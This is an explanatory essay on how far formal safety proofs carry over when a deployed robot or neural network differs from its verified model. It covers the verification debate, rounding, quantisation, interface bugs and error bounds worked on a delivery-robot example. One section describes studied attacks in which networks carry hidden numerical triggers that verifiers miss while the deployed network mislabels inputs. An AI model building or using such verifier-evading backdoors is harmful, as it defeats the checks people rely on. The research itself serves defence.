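# How much a safety proof transfers when the verified model differs from the deployed system

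## What a safety proof about a model establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels, railway control and aircraft collision avoidance, and more recently to robots and vehicles steered by neural networks. A test examines one run of a system, while a proof covers every run of a *model*, which is a mathematical description of the system. The *deployed system* is the control software and hardware in use, together with their surroundings, and it is what can cause harm. A *mismatch* is any difference between the model and the deployed system that could affect the proven property.

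The exact statement of what counts as safe is the *specification*. To conclude that a deployed system satisfies its specification because a model does, one needs an argument with three premises:

1. Proof: the model satisfies the specification.
2. Fit: the deployed system stands in a stated relation R to the model.
3. Preservation: if a model satisfies the specification, then any system that stands in relation R to it satisfies the specification too.

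A safety proof establishes only the proof premise. Fit is a claim about the physical world and has to be supported by measurement and inspection. Preservation is a separate mathematical theorem about R and the kind of specification, and it can fail even when the fit is excellent. Suppose R is "the average speed of the real robot is within 1% of the average speed in the model". Careful measurement may confirm this, yet the robot may still hit people whom the modelled robot avoids. If R is instead "the two behave identically", preservation is trivial, but no physical machine will satisfy R. A useful relation is one that a real system can satisfy and that still guarantees the property carries over from the model.

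*Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017), written for a European project on automated vehicles, wind turbines and robots, states that proofs are only relative to the model used. Whether they transfer to the system depends on a further relation between model and system. Researchers call the formal definition of such a relation a conformance relation, a term also used in the survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software controls a physical process. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) goes further, holding that any definitive statement about a system, including "it is safe", is really about a model of it. Lee calls this the Kopetz principle, after the engineer Hermann Kopetz, and observes that engineers often break it by pointing to an equation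 and calling it "the system".

### States, policies and chains

Most of these models have the same few parts. A *state* is everything the model records about the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a robot. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that picks an action from what the system observes. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and fixed probabilities for the next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action and turns the MDP into a *Markov chain*, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state.

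A Markov model makes the strong assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A robot whose brakes fade over a long trip violates this assumption unless the state includes brake temperature.

Other models use no probabilities. They describe motion with differential equations and allow disturbances, such as wind or a slippery floor, to take any value within a given set. The central object is the *reachable set*, which Hartung and colleagues define, for a given time and control input, as all the states the system can be in at that time, over every permitted starting state and disturbance. Software can rarely compute this set exactly, so verification tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set doesn't overlap the forbidden region, the exact one doesn't either. Such a calculation is *conservative*, meaning it tends to predict more danger than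 there is.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Probabilistic and set-based models support different kinds of specification. A probabilistic guarantee has the form "fails with probability at most p", so it allows failures but limits how often they happen. A set-based guarantee has the form "never enters this region", so a single run that enters the region refutes it.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a bouncing ball. The notation P → [α]Q means that if condition P holds at the start, condition Q holds in every state that system α can reach. In the example, the ball starts at height H, and Q is "the ball stays between the ground and H". Without further assumptions the claim is false, because a ball that starts with an upward velocity rises above H. Platzer's valid version assumes that the ball starts at rest, gravity pulls downwards,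 and the damping coefficient c, the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps at each bounce, equals 1.

Real balls lose speed when they bounce, so none of them satisfies the assumption c = 1 and, strictly speaking, Platzer's theorem doesn't transfer to any of them. But the same property holds for every c from 0 to 1, and a theorem about that whole range covers real balls. Proving the more general theorem takes little extra work here and makes it far easier to defend the premise that the model fits the real system.

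The two kinds of guarantee are sensitive to different errors. Suppose a model gives zero probability to some step into the forbidden region, and the true probability is one in a million. The set-based guarantee is then false of the deployed system. A probabilistic guarantee over a run of ten steps is off by at most about one in 100,000, which may not matter. But a set-based guarantee requires less knowledge of the world. For gusts of wind, it requires a limit on their strength but no information on how often they occur, whereas a probabilistic guarantee depends on their frequency. *What is a Good Model?*, a guide to modelling from Radboud University, gives a way to defend a simplified model in each case: an error margin if the model is quantitative, and an argument that the model permits more behaviours than the real artefact has if it is not.

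### Smith, Fetzer and the use of a relative proof

Computer scientists argued over these limits in the 1980s, when program verification was beginning to attract military and industrial money. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), prepared for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not considered.

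Smith argued that a program and its specification are both written in terms of a model, and that a proof of correctness only compares the program with the specification. Smith proposed calling the result "relative consistency" and dropping the word "correctness". A proof about the 1960 warning system would probably not have revealed the problem, because the program and the specification would have shared a model that left out the moon. Simulation has the same defect, because the simulator is also built from a model. In 1985 there was no theory of the relation between model and world, which is where Smith thought systems commonly fail.

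The specification can also fail to match what was intended. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into factors A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct, runs it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. Ruling out 1 would still allow −1 and −14. The three premises don't cover this kind of error, so the argument can be sound and still guarantee the wrong thing.

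In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, the University of Minnesota philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that complete reliability through verification was "not even a theoretical possibility". His target was a view associated with the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that purely deductive reasoning could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing a program. Hoare's statement circulated without his qualifying phrase, "in any given environment". When a reader pointed out the omission to the logician Jon Barwise, who had repeated the shortened version, Barwise answered that restoring the phrase settled little. "Environment" may mean the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, he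 argued, and Hoare's claim is plausible only for the model.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that it attacked a straw man, since verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about physical machines. Fetzer replied in the same issue that absolute verification, which is conclusive, does not apply to causal systems, which allow only relative verification, which is inconclusive. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and objected instead to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

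Despite the insults, the two sides were not far apart on the logic. By February 1990, Fetzer was arguing in an online post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, that formal proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, until then an opponent in the exchange, found almost nothing to disagree with. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the angry letter with nine others, later used nearly the same words as Smith in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

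The remaining disagreement was practical, about whether a proof is worth having when it cannot cover the physical machine. The best reply is that a proof relative to stated assumptions gives people a list of things to check. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) gives the example of a program that clears airplanes to land. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The other requires that the airplanes land safely, which also depends on sensors that locate the airplanes correctly, working radio links, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of airplanes outside the system. People can check each of these conditions. Without the proof, an accident could come from any of them or from an error in the program's logic, and nobody would know where to start looking. Smith had granted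 a similar point, that trying to prove something forces people to spell out the model, which often exposes errors.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treats verification as ordinary applied mathematics, whose theorems hold of the world to the extent that the model fits it. Barwise calls it the Fallacy of Identification to forget the difference between the model and the world. Barwise also separates two tasks that the debate had conflated. Proving that a program computes the intended algorithm requires a model of the computer, and such models are already good. It is far harder to prove that a whole computer system does its job in the world, which also requires a model of the surroundings and the users.

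Later experience with software supports the optimists on the narrower task. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on the machine, and argues that the automatic steps from one to the other introduce very few errors. But a Java procedure that returns i + 1 is correct for mathematical integers and wrong at 2³¹ − 1, the largest value of Java's int type, where the result wraps around to −2³¹. Most verification tools let the user reason with mathematical integers anyway, which is harmless if the input never gets that large. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked a colleague what was left to test in seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs for all its functions. The answer included code whose behaviour the proof assumes, unverified configurations, timing, and whether the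 programming interface is what people intended. Paulson adds that the evidence suggests bugs do not turn up in verified code, citing a study that found them in the unverified parts of the C compiler CompCert. Paulson thinks every assumption has to be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by proof.

This confidence is not fully justified for robots. Hähnle's argument depends on people having the blueprint for programs and programming languages because they designed them. Nobody has a blueprint for natural or social systems, such as the movements of pedestrians on a sidewalk. For a machine that acts among people, much of the model describes the things Barwise thought hardest to describe, so the record of verified kernels and compilers is weak evidence about how well such a model fits.

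### A delivery robot

A very small example is enough to make the problem numerical. A delivery robot follows a learned policy. Its model has three states: the robot is *driving*, has *arrived*, or has *collided*. The underlying MDP might offer several actions while driving, such as going fast or slowing down, but with the policy fixed only a Markov chain remains. At each step of driving, the robot moves to its next state with these probabilities:

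| Next state | Probability |
|---|---|
| Collided | 0.001 |
| Arrived | 0.099 |
| Still driving | 0.900 |

A delivery ends when it reaches the state "arrived" or "collided". The specification is that the probability of a delivery ending in a collision is at most 3%.

Let x be the probability that a robot now driving eventually collides. After one step there are three possibilities. It has collided, with probability 0.001. It has arrived, with probability 0.099, and can no longer collide. Or it is still driving, with probability 0.9, and because the chain has no memory its chance of an eventual collision is again x. Therefore

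x = 0.001 + 0.9x,

which gives 0.1x = 0.001 and x = 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. The same answer follows from adding up the chances of colliding at the first step, the second and so on: 0.001 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.001 × 10. In words, each step has a 10% chance of ending the delivery, and one ending in a hundred is a collision.

This is a complete proof, and it meets the requirement with two percentage points to spare. The same model has no set-based guarantee because *collided* is in the reachable set, so its safety depends entirely on the size of the probabilities.

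The proof premise is now settled. The simplest fit premise is almost certainly false. It would require that the real robot, at every step of every trip and whatever happened before, collides with probability exactly 0.001 and arrives with probability exactly 0.099. If that were true, preservation would be immediate and the real collision rate would be 1%. But those numbers are estimates from a limited number of trips or from a simulator, and sidewalks, weather and software all change afterward. The real robot can still meet the 3% requirement, because the proven collision rate is only 1%. The next question is how wrong the estimates can be before the requirement fails.

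## Where the running system departs from the verified one

The delivery robot may differ from its verified model in several ways. The model's two probabilities may be wrong. The robot may run a compressed copy of the network that the engineers verified. Its software may also freeze, and the model has no state for that. Estimating how much of a guarantee still holds starts with listing such differences.

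One way to list the differences is to follow a single decision through the machine. A sensor measures the world, software passes the measurement to the policy, a processor computes the policy's output, motors carry it out, and the world changes state. At each stage, an engineer writes down the proof's assumptions, compares them with the equipment that will run, and notes how a violation would show up in a test or a log. The specification needs the same check, although it isn't part of the machine.

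| Layer | What the proof usually assumes | How a breach shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formula captures what people mean by "safe" | Harm occurs while every proven statement remains true |
| Environment | The next state follows the model's probabilities or stays within its disturbance limits | Observed frequencies drift, or something happens that the model has no state for |
| Sensors | The policy receives the true state, or the true state plus a bounded error | Bad decisions cluster in certain places or conditions, such as near glass |
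| Policy | The network that runs is the network in the proof | The two give different outputs on the same recorded inputs |
| Software | The surrounding code delivers data complete, in order and on time | Crashes, frozen programs, stale or duplicated messages |
| Arithmetic | The processor computes with real numbers | Outputs change with the machine, the library or the number of inputs in a batch |
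| Hardware | Motors and brakes carry out each command fully and at once | Delays, resets, weaker braking than the model predicts |

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between simulation and reality into four groups: observation, action, transition and reward. These correspond roughly to the sensors, hardware, environment and specification in the table. The paper leaves out the other three layers because it assumes that the policy moves from the simulator to the real world unchanged. That assumption is often false, and the evidence is unusually precise because researchers can run both versions of a network on the same input.

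### Rounding and the order of additions

Most neural network verifiers treat weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited digits, but processors use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. A processor that adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format therefore has to round, and under the default rule it gets 16,777,216 again.

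Because rounding happens after every operation, the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when worked from left to right, but 1 if the processor does the subtraction first. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1. A neuron adds up hundreds of products, and a graphics processor computes parts of that sum in parallel, so the order depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations that don't match bit for bit, notes that addition order, the merging of operations and scheduling can make deployed results vary.

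Rounding can make even a one-line function lose a proven property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a larger input of about 15.000003 gives a lower output, about 0.93749994.

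### Networks that pass verification and fail when they run

Much of this research concerns *robustness*. A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the same label to every image within a set distance ε. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can systematically exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier, which is one designed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it as robust, found the image within ε that came closest to being mislabelled, and made tiny random changes to it until the running network mislabelled it.

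Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 32 small photographs from CIFAR-10, with five implementations of the same kind of network. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. Of these successes, 32 came with Winograd, a fast method of computing convolutions that has larger rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard reject the workaround of verifying for ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the error is smaller than the difference, and whoever designs the network can enlarge the error. They also tested CROWN, an *incomplete* verifier, which uses conservative approximations and sometimes fails to decide. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the dimmed ones, so its approximations prevented false certificates in this test. But CROWN issued false certificates too when Jia and Rinard built a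 network to induce them.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used the deployment environment as the trigger for changing an MNIST classifier's labels. They added a detector neuron whose weights have a different total depending on how the processor adds them. That total determines whether extra connections shift every label by one position. In the table, W is the number above which the format can't represent odd whole numbers, 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁵³ in 64-bit.

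| Network | What the detector adds | Environments with bad behaviour | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | W + 1 − W | One precision but not the other | 8 of 8 |
| Order1 | 15 blocks, each with large numbers that cancel around a 1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Order2 | 512 small numbers that total 2, then W − W | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then W − W | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

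The Precision network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. The three Order networks ran in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (two options), processor (ordinary or graphics) and batch size (one or ten images). With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, Order1 was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten.

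Of the eight verifiers, MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN missed the Precision, Order2 and Order3 triggers. The other four (DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) missed Precision and Order3 but detected Order2. Szász and colleagues attribute that detection to luck, since the four verifiers' methods don't guarantee it. When a verifier missed a trigger, it typically certified 94 to 97 of the first 100 test images as robust, about the same as for the original network.

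These attacks require control over the weights. Szász and colleagues concede that the enormous weights are easy to notice, although an attacker could spread them over several layers. A test on the target machine would also expose a network that mislabels almost everything. But an attacker could also make the trigger depend on a particular pixel value, so that ordinary test images might never set it off. Order3 is weaker evidence of danger, because it did not misbehave in any environment they tried.

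The best evidence on networks that nobody has tampered with comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray attacked a certifier whose machine-checked correctness proof covers only networks that compute with real numbers. On three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual values of ε, a search around every certified test image found no false certificates.

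Murray then added 1,000,000 to the output of each neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were now demonstrably false. For a similar CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were demonstrably false. Rounding therefore does little to weaken a real-number proof about an ordinarily trained network, but it may leave the proof worth very little if the network comes from someone untrustworthy.

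### What the remedies cost

Murray requires a larger safety margin. Let m be the winning label's lead over a competitor, and let L limit how fast that lead can change as the image changes. The real-number check requires m > Lε. Murray's check in effect requires m > Lε + E, where E limits the total effect of rounding on the comparison, over every image within ε. The stricter check lowers the share of MNIST images that are both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 the share falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when the check uses measurements from a 64-bit run. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it doesn't yet cover merged operations or code written for particular chips. There is also a gap between the verified certifier and the running one, because the proof covers the theory but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

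Another remedy is to keep the computing environment fixed. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation, is sound if it adds numbers in the same order and precision as the deployed network. If the order is unknown, a sound verifier has to cover the worst one, which they suspect is computationally intractable to find. *TAO* mentions libraries that give reproducible results but are considerably slower and require considerable engineering work. These drawbacks are easier to accept for a robot with one network on one chip than for an online service whose batch sizes change constantly.

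In principle, engineers could avoid the problem by verifying the program code instead of the mathematical network. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind, including networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest, so this method isn't ready for networks of useful size.

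### Quantised networks

*Quantisation* replaces a network's numbers with small integers, often 8-bit, to save memory and energy. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) describes the usual scheme, in which an integer q stands for the real number s(q − z), where the scale s and the zero point z are constants. A value that doesn't fit in the available bits becomes the nearest one that does.

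Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided the total doesn't overflow. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest using quantisation to make the network and the verifier agree exactly. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the processor's error is at most E and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ removes the error.

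A quantised network is a different function from the original, so a proof about one doesn't carry over to the other. According to *QVIP* (2022), earlier research had found that robustness doesn't consistently rise or fall with the number of bits, so a network can be robust at 6 and 10 bits but not at 8. *QVIP* also found that robustness could differ greatly between versions with similar accuracy, so an accuracy test is a poor check on whether robustness survived.

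*QEBVerif* (2022) computes a bound on the difference between the outputs of a network and its quantised version. In its experiments, fewer bits tended to mean larger errors and less robustness. This trend allows for exceptions, so it isn't enough to infer the robustness of one version from that of another.

The safest course is to verify the version that will run, but this takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to individual bits. The problem is therefore at least as hard as the usual real-number version, which is NP-complete, and probably harder. The networks in *QVIP*'s tests had fewer than 900 neurons.

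### Bugs at the edge of verified software

The software layer has a longer record. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three had machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
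|---|---|
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Shim layer | 11 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

The *shim layer* is the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for instance, erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, a function generated from verified code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct but ran out of memory, and the proof did not cover memory use.

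The bugs in the verification tools undermine the proof itself. If IronFleet's prover crashed, its build program could report success for any code, even code with a false assertion. One of the two specification bugs is open to dispute. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice, and its developers replied that their definition of correctness did not rule this out.

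Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, even though they looked for them specifically. In a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, the pattern supports Paulson's view that bugs rarely turn up in the verified code itself. It also suggests checking the interface code and the tools for mismatches. The faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long, and tests aimed at it and at the tools caught 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three research prototypes and concentrated on source code and specifications, so it could easily have missed faults in operating systems and hardware.

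### A verified racing car and its lidar

A robot also depends on its sensors. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a right-angled hallway corner using lidar, which measures distance by bouncing light off surfaces. Their model contained equations for the car's motion at constant throttle and a formula for the distance to the walls along each lidar ray. The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls throughout a seven-second run, starting from any point in a band 20 centimetres wide.

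The tool verified seven of the 12 networks that used 21 lidar rays. On the other five, it ran out of time or crashed, which doesn't show that those networks were unsafe. The researchers then drove the car ten times with each network in a real hallway with the same dimensions. Some surfaces there were reflective, and when a ray bounced away, the lidar registered no obstacle in that direction. They did the runs once with most of these surfaces covered and once with none covered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier to satisfy than the specification.

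| | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified networks | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five other networks | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Even in the covered hallway, six runs by verified networks ended in a crash, although a set-based guarantee allows none. The verified networks were safe in 91% of runs there and the others in 90%, which gives little support to Ivanov and colleagues' claim that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in that hallway. In the uncovered hallway, five of the verified networks had 9 safe runs out of ten each, but the other two had only 0 and 2.

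To verify the two fragile networks, the tool had to cut the band of starting positions into slices of 0.2 centimetres, while slices of 0.5 centimetres were enough for the other five. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for thinner slices as a sign that a network may be sensitive to small changes in its input. They reproduced much of the bad driving in simulation by deleting five lidar rays near the corner, but could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. The proof covered many starting positions but only one idealised lidar, so certifying such a car also requires a model of perception error.

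### The delivery robot's list

For the delivery robot, the list should separate wrong probabilities from other mismatches. A mismatch is one of wrong probabilities if the robot still moves among *driving*, *arrived* and *collided* with a fixed chance of each at every step, and only those chances differ from 0.001, 0.099 and 0.900.

| Layer | Mismatch | Can new probabilities express it? |
|---|---|---|
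| Specification | The robot makes a cyclist swerve and fall without touching anyone | No. The model has no state for harm without a collision |
| Environment | A new school brings more children onto the sidewalk | Yes. The collision probability rises above 0.001 |
| Sensors | Lidar reports open space where there is a glass shopfront | Yes, if the robot passes glass at a steady rate |
| Policy | An 8-bit network replaces the verified 32-bit one | Yes, but engineers have to estimate the probabilities again |
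| Software | The planning program freezes and the robot blocks the sidewalk | No. The delivery never ends, and the model has no state for a stalled robot |
| Arithmetic | Rounding occasionally tips a close decision from braking to driving on | Yes, if this happens at a steady rate |
| Arithmetic | A software update sets off a hidden trigger in the network | Yes, but the new values may be nowhere near the old ones |
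| Hardware | The brakes fade during a long trip | No. The chance of a collision depends on how long the robot has been driving |

The gap between the proven 1% and the permitted 3% does not cover the mismatches marked "no", because the 1% was calculated without them. To cover them, engineers have to change the model or the specification, for example by adding a "stalled" state or counting falls as well as collisions.

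## How far a guarantee can fall for a given modelling error

Several entries on the delivery robot's list affect only the probabilities in its model. If engineers can bound the error in those probabilities, they can calculate how far the collision rate could rise above the proven 1% without having to build a new model. This section assumes for now that they have the bound, because finding it takes data and is a separate problem.

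### Errors that build up step by step

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that at each step of driving, the real robot collides with probability 0.002 and arrives with probability 0.098, while the model has 0.001 and 0.099. The total variation distance is then 0.001, because no event's probability differs by more than that. The *L1 distance* is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. It is always twice the total variation distance, so here it is 0.002. Papers differ in which of the two they use, so it is easy to be wrong by a factor of two.

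The *overlap* between the two distributions is found by adding the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome, which here gives 0.001 + 0.098 + 0.900 = 0.999. The overlap always equals 1 minus the total variation distance.

Now let d be a limit on the distance at every state. Imagine running the model and the deployed system side by side from the same starting state, with their random choices linked so that they take the same step as often as possible. Because the overlap is at least 1 − d, they can agree on the first step with at least that probability. If they agree, they are again in the same state, and they can agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − d. They therefore take the same H steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᴴ. Only a run on which they have separated can fail in one and not in the other, so the probability of failure within H steps differs by at most

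1 − (1 − d)ᴴ,

which is never more than Hd. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general form of this bound and showed that it is tight, meaning that some pair of models reaches it. It covers any property that depends only on what happens in the first H steps, such as "stops within five steps of seeing a child".

For the robot, let d = 0.001 and H = 100. The bound is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Added to the proven 1%, that allows a collision rate of 10.5%, which fails the 3% requirement. A shorter horizon doesn't help much, because the total stays below 3% only for the first 21 steps, and 11% of the modelled deliveries are still under way at that point. As H grows, the bound approaches 100%.

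Bian and Abate also relate the distance to how well an observer can tell the model from the system. A fair coin selects one of the two, and the observer guesses which it was from a single run of H steps. The best possible observer is right with probability ½ plus half the distance between the two distributions of runs. For the robot over 100 steps, that probability is at most 54.8%. An error large enough to make the proven guarantee useless may therefore be almost undetectable from the log of a single trip.

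### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a version of this calculation. A policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. The policy's *value* is its expected discounted total reward, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99. If the reward is 1 for each step without a collision and 0 otherwise, the value is the expected discounted count of collision-free steps.

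Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the *simulation lemma* in 2002 to limit the error in a policy's value when the model is wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its usual modern form. If rewards are off by at most ε_R, and each state's transition probabilities by at most ε_T in L1 distance, the value of a fixed policy is off by at most

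ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Kearns and Singh limited the error in each probability, which allows a much larger total error. If a state has 1,000 possible successors and each probability is off by 0.00002, the total (L1) error can reach 0.02.

Lobel and Parr replaced this limit with a smaller one:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The proof uses the overlap between the model's distribution over states and the system's, which is still at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. With no reward error, the expected reward at step t can differ only by the part that does not overlap, which is at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over all steps gives the new formula. The older proof in effect adds ε_T/2 to the misplaced probability at every step. With ε_T = 0.02, this total reaches 100% at step 100 and 200% at step 200, although a probability cannot exceed 100%.

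For γ = 0.99 and no reward error, the two limits compare as follows, out of a maximum value of 100:

| L1 transition error | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.04 | 198 | 66.4 |

For small errors, the original lemma and its tight version give nearly the same guarantee. At an error of 0.02, however, the original lemma preserves almost none of the guarantee, while the tight version preserves about half.

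Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that no formula in the same quantities can give a tighter bound. In the model, the process stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the system, it has a probability of ε_T/2 per step, here 1%, of moving to a state that gives no reward, and it stays there. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance of stopping at each step, so adding another 1% chance roughly halves the expected number of rewarded steps, from 100 to 50.25.

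Both versions apply to one fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that if engineers instead train the best policy for the model and deploy it, it falls short of the best policy for the real system by at most twice the bound. Discounting is a more serious limitation for safety. At γ = 0.99, an accident 500 steps from now counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one, which few people who write safety requirements would accept.

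### Weighting the error by time spent driving

The 9.5% bound is too pessimistic for the robot because it allows for a new error at each of 100 steps. In the model, each step of driving ends the trip with probability 0.1, so the robot drives for ten steps on average. After it arrives, errors in the driving probabilities can't cause a collision.

To use this, let x be the model's collision probability and y the real one. Write c, a and r for the model's probabilities of colliding, arriving and still driving, and c′, a′ and r′ for the real ones. Then x = c + rx and y = c′ + r′y. Subtracting and rearranging gives

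(1 − r)(y − x) = (c′ − c) × 1 + (a′ − a) × 0 + (r′ − r) × y.

The right-hand side is the change in an average when the probabilities change. The quantity being averaged is the chance of an eventual collision after the step: 1 if the robot has collided, 0 if it has arrived, and y if it is still driving. Since this quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most the total variation distance d. Dividing by 1 − r = 0.1 gives

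y − x ≤ 10d = 0.01.

The real collision rate is therefore at most 2%, and the robot passes. The multiplier of ten comes from the model alone, so the bound doesn't require knowing how long the real robot drives. The bound can't be improved for this robot, because moving 0.001 of probability from "arrived" to "collided" gives a collision rate of 0.002/0.1, which is exactly 2%.

The bound also holds if the real probabilities change during the trip, as long as they stay within d of the model's at every step. It can therefore cover the fading brakes on the robot's list if the fading is slight.

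For a larger model, the rule is to multiply the error at each state by the expected number of visits to that state in the model, and sum the results. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) applies a discounted version of this rule to neural networks that learn to predict an environment. It bounds how much a policy loses by being optimal for the learned model instead of the real environment. The bound averages the total variation error over the states and actions visited in the learned model by the policy that is optimal in that model and the policy that is optimal in the real environment, so an error in a state that neither policy visits there does not affect the bound. For a deployed robot, this suggests measuring the model's accuracy first on the streets where the robot spends most of its time.

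It is safe to use the model's visits, even though the real robot may reach states that the modelled one never does. To reach such a state, the real robot must first take a step that the model gets wrong, from a state that the modelled robot does visit. The bound already counts that step as certain failure, so whatever happens afterwards can't make the total worse.

### A missing transition

The weighted bound gives no useful guarantee if the model stays in some state for ever, because the expected number of visits is then infinite. Suppose the robot is parked on a slope. In the model, it stays parked with probability 1, so it is provably safe for ever. The real brake slips with probability 0.000001 per second, so the real robot eventually rolls into traffic.

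| Time parked | Steps of one second | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 28 hours | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 12 days | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 116 days | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

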